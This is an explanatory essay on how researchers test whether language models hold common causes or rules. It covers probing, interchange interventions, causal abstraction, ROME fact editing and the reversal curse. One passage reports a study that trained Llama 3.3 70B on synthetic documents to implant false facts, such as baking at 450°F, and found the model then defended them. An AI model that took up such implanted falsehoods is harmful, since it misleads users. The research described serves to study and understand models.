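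Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, each with either the right or the wrong answer, and looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They included questions from conversations in which the user had declared "opposite day" and asked for false answers, to avoid finding a direction that only tracked what the model was inclined to answer.

They then had the model process two existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The direction still separated right answers from wrong ones for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed, and the answers the researchers counted as wrong now lay on the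 "factual" side. After the conversation about chakras, the accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

The direction may have changed its meaning, or it may never have stood for truth and always represented something like what the chatbot would assert in its current role. The second description fits another experiment better. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. On either description, the same answer to the same question can lie on different sides of the direction at different points in a conversation, so a rule that seems to operate through this direction in short prompts may not do so in long ones.

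Some features are more stable than this. The weekdays, for example, keep their arrangement in very different texts. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a smaller Gemma model and nearly absent in the smallest. They also measured the direction while the model processed an answer they had supplied, so they can't tell whether the reversal helped cause the change in the model's own answers. In separate experiments, they changed activations before the model answered, and the same change sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

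## Testing for a common cause by intervention

A network can contain information that makes no difference to what it does. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one added unit, whose value is negative when the subject of a sentence is masculine and positive when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this unit without error, but the unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy would give exactly the same outputs as the original. Real models have no such unit, but they often have directions that separate inputs by a feature that plays no part in the task.

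Even when a model contains the values that a rule calls for, researchers have to change them to find out whether they affect the output.

### Generality and specificity

Suppose researchers change a suspected common cause so that a model should now place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The *generality* of the change is the share of outputs covered by the rule that change as they should, here the share of tower prompts that the model now completes with "Madrid". Its *specificity* is the share of all other outputs that stay the same. If the change turns 36 of 40 tower answers into "Madrid" and alters 10 of 200 other answers, its generality is 90% and its specificity is 95%. Answers that turn into nonsense don't count towards generality, because breaking the model could also produce them.

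If the tower answers have a common cause, changing it should give 100% generality and 100% specificity, as Budding points out. If the model has memorised the 40 sentences separately, changing one of them gives a generality of only 2.5%. Specificity would still be 100%, so high specificity on its own is not evidence against memorisation.

Real scores usually fall in between, and then it matters which prompts failed. If the model has one process for English and another for French, changing the English process won't affect the French prompts. With four French prompts among the 40, generality is again 90%, but all four failures have the same explanation. Four failures with no clear pattern would be harder to interpret. Imperfect scores may also mean that the change missed the common cause, as Budding notes, or that superposition makes common causes overlap.

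The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. A change to the tower's location is unlikely to affect answers about photosynthesis, so prompts about the Louvre or the tower's height test specificity better. To measure generality, researchers have to decide how far the rule extends. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview in the university magazine Cursor, Budding imagines changing a model so that it places Paris in Italy, and asks whether it would then treat the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower as Italian. If it didn't, it would fail the test for a rule about everything in Paris, but it might still pass for a rule about the city alone.

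### Swapping a value between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's state with the value that part had for a different input. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing a + b and then adding c. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, the *base* input. According to the rule, the intermediate value is 3 and the answer is 6.
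2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 6, the *source* input, and record the activations of the state that supposedly holds a + b. According to the rule, this value is 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace that state's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the answer with the rule's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

The correct answer is 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so the network would not normally answer 12 to either. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

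A single successful swap may fit several rules. If the state held b + c instead, the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held a + c, the answer would be 2 + 10, which is 12 too. The three rules agree here because each number in the source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base. With a less regular source, they give different answers, as the table shows.

| What the swapped state holds | Answer with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with source 4 + 6 + 9 |
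| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore have to choose pairs for which the rival rules predict different answers. Otherwise, a score of 100% would not rule out any of the three orders of addition.

Evans's evidence from speakers who lose sentences is evidence from damage, which shows only that something depends on a state. Swapping the state between two sentences tests what it contributes. In Davies's grid of memory cells, cutting one supply line removes ten sentences, although the line carries no information about what they mean. Swapping the supply between two sentences would change nothing, because it is the same whichever sentence the speaker hears.

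### Causal abstraction

The swap test is part of the theory of causal abstraction, a way to match a simple causal description to a detailed one. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and several groups of colleagues developed the theory for neural networks between 2021 and 2025.

To compare a simple causal model with a network, someone pairs each variable in the simple model with a separate group of units and specifies which activations of the group correspond to which value of the variable. This pairing is an *alignment*. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if, for every change to those groups of units,

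translation of (the network's state after the change) = the simple model's state after the translated change

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. A network receives four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes if both pairs match (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or if neither does. The simple model first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network, two units handle the first pair, with activations max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the inputs match, both activations are 0. Otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The model's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two units having the same activation.

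Here a swap has to include both units. The inputs 0 and 1 give the activations 0 and 1, while the inputs 1 and 1 give 0 and 0. Swapping only the first unit from the second case into the first has no effect, because its activation is 0 in both cases. Swapping both units changes a pair that doesn't match into one that does, which reverses the network's answer.

Causal abstraction resembles causal systematicity, because the simple model may have a variable that plays a role in every case of a rule. If the network has a matching state, that state is a good candidate for Davies's common cause. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* stresses that a model counts as an abstraction only under a chosen alignment, much as Davies calls a process systematic only relative to a pattern.

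But a memorised list is also a causal model. A model with 100 separate entries could be an abstraction of Evans's speaker who learned 100 sentences one by one. Causal abstraction is therefore evidence of an implicit rule only if the simple model has a shared variable for the cases in question. It doesn't distinguish implicit rules from explicit ones, since a program that looks up a stored statement of the rule could have the same abstraction as a network that stores no such statement. It also applies to systems that Davies's first condition excludes, such as a real heart, because it doesn't require inputs and outputs to mean anything.

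The two notions also differ over where the cause is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. The stricter version described above, *constructive* abstraction, is closer to Davies's demand for a component because it gives each variable its own group of units. It is still more permissive than Davies about shared properties, because the alignment may assign the same value to activations with nothing obvious in common.

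### Searching for something to swap

In a large network, the value of a + b may lie along a direction that involves thousands of units. *Distributed alignment search*, another method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for such a direction. If d is a direction of length 1, the swap is

new state = base state + [d · (source state − base state)] × d

This gives the new state the source's value along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two units, which are at (3, 1) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run. The intervention should change the sum from 4 to 6. Swapping only the first unit gives a sum of 2, and swapping only the second gives 8. Swapping along the direction of the sum gives (4, 2), which has the right sum and keeps the original difference between the units.

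The search begins with an arbitrary direction, makes many swaps, and adjusts the direction to make the rule's predictions more probable. The network's weights do not change. If one direction isn't enough, the search can use several, which together span a *subspace*. Researchers then calculate the score on pairs left out of the search. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald base their experiments in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* on swaps of this kind.

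The search adjusts the direction until the swaps succeed, so their success is weaker evidence than it would be if researchers had picked the state beforehand for some other reason.

### What makes an intervention precise

Budding's dissertation uses "surgical" interventions to identify common causes and builds its criteria on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward sets out conditions for an intervention that can show whether X causes Y. In simplified form, they are:

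1. The intervention changes X.
2. It alone determines the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It doesn't vary together with any other cause of Y that acts independently of X.

If Y changes under such an intervention, X is a cause of Y. In the addition test, X is the state that holds a + b, and Y is the answer. Researchers can easily meet the first two conditions by overwriting X's activations. They can meet the fourth by choosing pairs in which the inserted sum is uncorrelated with c, which also affects the answer.

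The third condition is the difficult one, because nobody knows in advance which combination of units makes up X. A swap may also change something outside X that affects the answer, so the answer may match the prediction even if X plays no part in producing it.

### Changes through the wrong path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but stays at 0 for every input. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so for any input it alone determines the output.

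Suppose three hidden units connect to the output with weights of 0, 2 and 1. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units, turns the first state into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been swapped. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and passes it to the output through the second unit, which is normally inactive. A search for a direction could therefore find this one and give it a perfect score.

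One control is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap with what is left. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is at 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1 and the apparent cause disappears. Another control is to compare how much the inputs vary along the two parts of the direction, which would show that the second unit never varies.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that it isn't necessarily a problem if an intervention changes something the rest of the network ignores. In the three-unit network, for example, the direction (1, 0, 1) also includes the disconnected first unit, but a swap along it changes the output through the third unit, as in a normal run. The effect remains when we remove the first unit from this direction. So this control is more informative than just checking whether the direction includes a disconnected part.

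*Parasite Features* describes a version of the problem that is harder to detect, because both parts of the direction are active in normal runs. Suppose somebody proposes an absurd rule for the model with the idle gender unit, by which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The unit is at −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but the form of the verb depends on another direction, which is at −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter", and the source has "woman" instead of "man". The table shows the results of swapping different parts of the state.

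| Part swapped | Gender unit | Number direction | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | −1 | is |
| The diagonal between the two | 0 | 1 | are |
| The gender unit alone | 2 | −1 | is |
| The number direction alone | −2 | −1 | is |
| Both, and so the whole state | 2 | −1 | is |

Swapping along the diagonal gives the answer that the absurd rule predicts, although gender has no effect on the verb in this model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such "parasite features" in trained language models when they ran experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

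Checking the model's ordinary behaviour would show that this rule is wrong, since the model writes "The woman next to the counter is". This check won't help if the rule fits the outputs and only the proposed process is wrong. Swapping each part separately would help then, as would swapping the whole state. If swapping in the whole state from the source run leaves the verb unchanged but swapping in one part of it changes the verb, that part must be doing something it doesn't do in a normal run.

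In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use the swap of the whole state as their baseline because it involves no learning. They prove that if one divides a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping the parts add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the table, the diagonal raises the number direction by 2, and the direction at right angles to it would lower it by 2, so the overall change is zero.

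Swaps often change the output more than replacing the whole input does. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether a film was "great" or "terrible". A swap along one learned direction just before the output changed the log odds three times as much as replacing the whole review did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. This happens largely because the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction so that a swap along it matched the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it counts a swap as correct even if it changes the output three times too much.

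Swapping the whole state would not have exposed the error in the three-unit network, because swapping either the misleading direction or the whole state changes the output from 1 to 5. Exposing the error there requires removing the disconnected part.

### Backups and copies

Interventions can also miss a real cause if a backup takes over, as Clouseau's second belief might have done. Suppose that component A adds 3 to a model's score for "Paris", and that a backup B adds nothing while A is working but adds 3 if A is removed. Removing either component alone leaves the score at 3, while removing both lowers it to 0. *Causal Interventions*, a set of research notes, therefore treats the effect of removing one component as a lower bound on its role, and recommends removing suspected backups along with it. Woodward's account supports a similar control, holding the backup at its usual value (here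 0) while removing A.

A swap is less likely to activate a backup, because A keeps working with a different value. But a swap can mislead when the network stores the same value more than once. Suppose the adding network keeps two copies of a + b and uses their average. Replacing one copy of 3 with 9 gives an average of 6 and an answer of 9, whereas the rule predicts 12. Replacing both gives 12. Researchers who tested only one copy at a time would reject a rule that the network follows.

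A model that has a backup can still be following a rule rather than a memorised list. If A and B can each handle every prompt about the tower, the model has two common causes, one of which is a backup. In a list, each state handles only one prompt. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing A and B together and checking whether all the tower answers change or only some.

### A search that can fit any rule

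A search is more powerful if it can transform the activations non-linearly instead of only looking for directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these transformations are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can count as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

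Each input leaves a distinct pattern in a layer. A flexible enough alignment can identify the input from that pattern, compute a + b itself, and then set the activations to values that make the rest of the network output 12. The alignment would do the adding, and the network might work in a completely different way. The network could in principle be a long list of cases, like Block's conversation machine.

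Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice on the task of comparing two pairs, with a list of four numbers in place of each 0 or 1. In a trained three-layer network, a linear search scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the results of the comparisons are harder to find there. The difference between layers vanished with a non-linear search. The most flexible search scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

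They found the same with language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed rule first registers the order in which the names occur and then picks the name. Non-linear searches fitted this rule perfectly to untrained models of every size, and could also fit it to the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

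An untrained network is a useful control, because any success there must come largely from the search for an alignment. Testing the alignment on new material is another control. When Sutter and colleagues searched with one set of names and tested with another, the score was low. Testing on new sentences alone would not have been enough, because the alignments did carry over to unseen examples with familiar names.

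The proof does not apply when the search is restricted to linear directions, and the linear scores followed the Pythia model's own progress during training much more closely. But restricting the search this way means assuming that the network codes the relevant information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. A linear search would miss a rule that works through a non-linear code. It can also still give wrong results, since it sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and *Parasite Features* found its false causes with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear code.

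Geiger and colleagues think the best way to approach disputes over which alignments to allow is through generalisation and prediction. For the adding network, this would mean searching for an alignment on small numbers, fixing it, and then predicting the results of swaps between larger numbers without adjusting it further.

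## Applying the test to a stored fact

Suppose researchers edit a language model until it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". If the model follows a rule about the tower's location, other answers should change too. The pattern P consists of all prompts whose answers depend on the tower being in Paris. The main alternative explanation is that the model has a separate association for each wording. The table shows what each explanation predicts for other prompts after the edit.

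| Kind of prompt | Example | If P has one common cause | If each wording has its own association |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" | Rome | Paris |
| Description | "Gustave Eiffel's iron landmark stands in" | Rome | Paris |
| Consequence | "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Italy | France |
| Reversal | "The most famous iron tower in Paris is the" | No longer "Eiffel Tower" | Eiffel Tower |
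| Neighbouring subject | "The Louvre is in" | Paris | Paris |

A real model need not match either column in every row. If its answers to the rewordings share one cause but its answers about the consequences have other causes, the model follows a narrower rule than the one that covers all of P.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with two models, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They began with *causal tracing*, a method for finding the internal states that matter most to an answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

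1. Run the model normally and record all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model is likely to get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state to its recorded value.

The effect of that state is

P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention layers up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of a name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve what it has learned about the subject, and attention later carries the result to the last word of the prompt.

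If they are right, many rewordings meet even Davies's strict condition on shared input properties. The model's state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so its state at "Needle" is identical in all prompts that begin with "The Space Needle". But those prompts include ones about the Space Needle's height, so this state can't be a cause of only the location answers.

Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts with a method they called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns *keys* into *values*. The key k\* is the pattern of activations that reaches this matrix at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several texts that end with the name. The new value v\* is a vector that makes "Rome" likely when the layer outputs it. The researchers find v\* by a search, with a penalty for changing what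 the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a". They then change the matrix so that, for any key k,

new output for k = old output for k + s × (v\* − old output for k\*)

where s = (k · C⁻¹k\*) / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*), and the matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text. For the tower's own key, s is 1, so the layer outputs exactly v\*. To see what happens to other keys, ignore C and suppose that the tower's key is (1, 0). If an unusual sentence gives the tower the key (0.9, 0.4), s is 0.9 and most of the change applies. If the Brandenburg Gate has the key (0.1, 1), s is only 0.1. How general and how specific the edit is therefore depends largely on how much the keys overlap.

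To test such edits, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and prompts about neighbouring subjects. These are subjects that share the old answer, such as the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, which are both in Paris. The table gives their results for 2,000 edits of GPT-J. The first two columns of figures show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more probable for neighbouring subjects.

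| Change to GPT-J | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on how far weights can move | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| Rank-one edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

On 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, the rank-one edit scored 100% on the edited prompts, 96.4% on rewordings and 75.4% on prompts about related subjects. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes succeeded on nearly all the edited prompts but fewer than half of the rewordings. These scores are lenient because they compare only two possible answers. In GPT-J, the rank-one edit made the new answer more probable than the old one by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompts, but 74.1 on the rewordings. The test was also limited because all the rewordings kept the subject's name.

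### What the edit shows about the original fact

Budding bases her empirical argument on these results, which come close to the perfect generality and specificity that she expects of a common cause. She concludes that the edited part of the model functions as a kind of common cause, and that the experiment is compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models. She also mentions a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then generated text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it, so an edit can affect more than rewordings of the edited fact.

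The common cause would have to be the association between the tower's key and its value. It can't be the whole feed-forward layer, because that layer also processes the Louvre and everything else. The evidence that the association is specific is somewhat better than the score of 78.9% suggests, because the unedited GPT-J scored only 83.0%, so most of the shortfall existed before the edit.

The more serious problem is that the edit inserts a new answer, which may outweigh the old ones without removing them. Suppose a model has memorised 40 sentences about the tower, and each memory adds 3 to the score for "Paris" in its own sentence. An edit that adds 10 to the score for "Rome" whenever the tower's name occurs will change all 40 answers to "Rome" and leave the 40 memories in place. The edit's generality is 100%, even though the original answers had 40 separate causes. The result shows that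 one change can control the answers to all the rewordings, but it doesn't show that a single state produced the original answers.

Evidence from learning avoids this problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained the largest GPT-3 model on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. Given prompts that were not in the training data, such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. If it had only memorised a list of sentences, we would have no reason to expect this. (When the facts put the name first and the prompts asked for the description, the figure was 50%, partly because a long description is harder to match exactly.) However, the model had seen many wordings of each fact, whereas Evans's learner needs to hear only a small part of the language.

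### Where the fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that rank-one edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, and took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The successful editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact in several different layers and measured each edit's increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

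The average success of edits was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

Nearly all the edits outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The lack of a connection is therefore not just due to the high success rate of the original edits.

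Their tentative explanation is that many layers *could* store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in others. The 40 memories raised the same problem. The rewordings may still have a common cause, since Davies's test doesn't require the cause to be in one layer. Budding accepts that it may extend over several layers, perhaps with some duplication. But a successful edit is no longer evidence that the edited layer contains the original cause.

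Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about a more general trait, how truthfully the model Alpaca-7B answers questions. Its attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads, and a probe picked out 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads did little. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit in each case, the random heads worked about as well as the selected ones. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of those edits were as effective as retraining all the attention layers. The better the search for an edit, the less its success reveals about the place where it was made, and ROME also relies on a search to find v\*.

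Successful rank-one editing also doesn't show that a layer normally works as a memory with keys and values. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the method starts from the observation that one can regard *any* linear transformation as such a memory. The researchers applied the method to several kinds of weight matrix in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

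### Consequences that do not follow

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits carry over to consequences of this kind. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that succeeded on the original question, and only further questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of ROME on GPT-2 XL.

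| What the test covers | Example | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequences | Prince is now Nicholas's brother | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include that of Nicholas | 37.9% |
| Descriptions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Nicholas | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

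When a question merely used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", models gave the new answer at least 86.8% of the time with every model and method tested. The Eiffel Tower is a well-known subject, and edits to such subjects did worst in some tests. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

The models can draw many of these conclusions when the prompt states the fact. Cohen and colleagues tested this without changing the weights, by beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With LLaMA, average accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than with ROME. So a lack of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain why models fail to draw these conclusions from a fact stored in their weights.

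The failures don't fit the list of separate associations very well either. If the model stored such a list, the edit would leave the old answers in place. But when Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models, the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or wrote something like "unknown". The edit had evidently affected the process that produces these answers but had not supplied the right content. That could mean the consequences share a cause with the original fact and ROME changes that cause too crudely.

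The low score for other facts about the subject is harder to reconcile with the edited state being a common cause for only one fact. If editing the fact about Prince's siblings also disturbs the model's answer about his mother, the edited state may be a cause of everything the model says about Prince. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects would not reveal this, because they test only whether answers about other subjects change.

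### From A to B but not back

Berglund and colleagues found a sharper limit when they reversed their questions. A model that had learned "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" could name the composer but could not say who Uriah Hawthorne was. On facts like this one, with the description first, reversing the question cut accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%. On facts learned with the name first, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. They called this the *reversal curse*. Using more wordings, larger models and extra examples of facts in both orders did not remove it.

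The reversal failure is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a parent for 79% of the celebrity questions, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. As with consequences, models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

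Rank-one edits have the same limit. Meng and colleagues say that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement require two separate edits. This makes sense if the name "Space Needle" serves as a key, because a prompt that asks for the name doesn't contain it. The forward and reversed prompts then lack the shared input property that would let one common cause act on both.

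The reversal curse depends partly on training. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversals by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

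A model that answers in both directions may still have learned two associations, one for each order, rather than having one cause for both answers. A person might likewise learn a word list from English to French and again from French to English. To find out, researchers would have to edit the fact in one direction and ask about it in the other. Newer models that get more reversed questions right than GPT-4 did would need the same test.

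### A newer model and a deeper change

GPT-J dates from 2021, and Budding thinks it reasonable to expect that later, better models also have tacit knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 70B to test how deeply a model takes in a false fact. One of their 24 facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

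AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits specific weights, mostly failed these tests. It often produced one consequence of the fact but not the others, much as ROME had in older models. This comparison may be a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to split a description several paragraphs long into single-sentence edits.

Ordinary training worked better than the targeted edits. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then often applied the fact in tasks that did not mention it, and its responses defended the fact against another model's counterarguments. So facts in this model can have far-reaching effects, although the targeted edits didn't produce them.

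This isn't yet evidence of one common cause. The documents came from a description that included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned some of them separately. That is less plausible for remote implications, such as how a false law of gravity changes estimates of astronomers' chances of finding exoplanets. But a new fact can also coexist with an old one. After training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text, so its answers about gravity evidently did not all depend on one state.

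### Whether one fact is a rule

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can be written as a rule, though it may seem odd to call it one: "if the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, answer 'Paris'". This rule covers prompts that nobody has written yet. But if P contains only rewordings of the question, the right answer is always the same, so a model only has to recognise them as the same question to follow the rule. Learning this rule doesn't teach the model where any other building is, whereas someone who has learned to add can work out sums they have never seen.

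Evans's axiom that "a" denotes John is also a single fact. It is useful in his theory because it combines with ten predicates to yield ten different truth conditions. The tower's location could play a similar part if the model combined it with other facts, such as that Paris is in France, to work out the tower's country. Testing a fact's consequences is therefore better than testing rewordings for showing whether a model uses the fact as a speaker uses an axiom. But a model that fails this test may have learned the tower's country separately, as many people probably have.

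The feed-forward layer multiplies every input by the same matrix, so in Cummins's terms it executes the association. It doesn't search for an entry by key, as a database does, so the terms "keys" and "values" don't show that the rule is explicit.

The case for a common cause is strongest for rewordings that keep the tower's name, where evidence from both editing and learning supports it. Rewordings that use other names for the tower probably share that cause. For descriptions and consequences, the edits succeed too rarely to support a single cause, but the failures don't rule one out because they look like damage from the edits. Forward and reversed prompts seem to have separate causes, at least in models trained only to continue text. The cause that the rewordings share may be a state for the Eiffel Tower in general, since the edits disturb so many other facts about it. In that case, the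 model has something closer to Evans's state for a name than to a rule about where the tower is.

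## Applying the test to a rule of grammar

Prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location usually contain its name, and they all have the same answer. A rule of grammar is a fairer test because it covers an unlimited number of sentences, which need not share any particular word. An English verb agrees with its subject in "The keys are" and in "The boy near the cars greets", and no model can have memorised every such sentence. If one state inside a model handles agreement in all of them, it must respond to something as abstract as being the subject. Chomsky held that speakers have internalised rules of this kind. Researchers can look for such rules in a language model by intervention.

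Here too, a model might follow a simple alternative rule, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun or with the first noun in the sentence. The table shows which verb each rule predicts.

| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The keys | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
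| The friend that the lawyers | like | like | likes |
| The friend that the lawyers near the judge | like | likes | likes |

A model that completes all four correctly doesn't follow either rival rule everywhere. It might still use one of them for the easy sentences, where all the rules give the same answer.

### Number units in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found this in a network that predates today's large language models. This *recurrent* network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries its activations forward. Each unit has gates that control whether it keeps its stored value or takes in a new one. The network had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, with no special training on agreement.

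The researchers set each of the network's 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn and checked which form of the verb it preferred. Only two of these changes consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance. Zeroing one unit lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92% to 48% but hardly affected sentences with singular subjects. Zeroing the other lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2% and had little effect on sentences with plural subjects.

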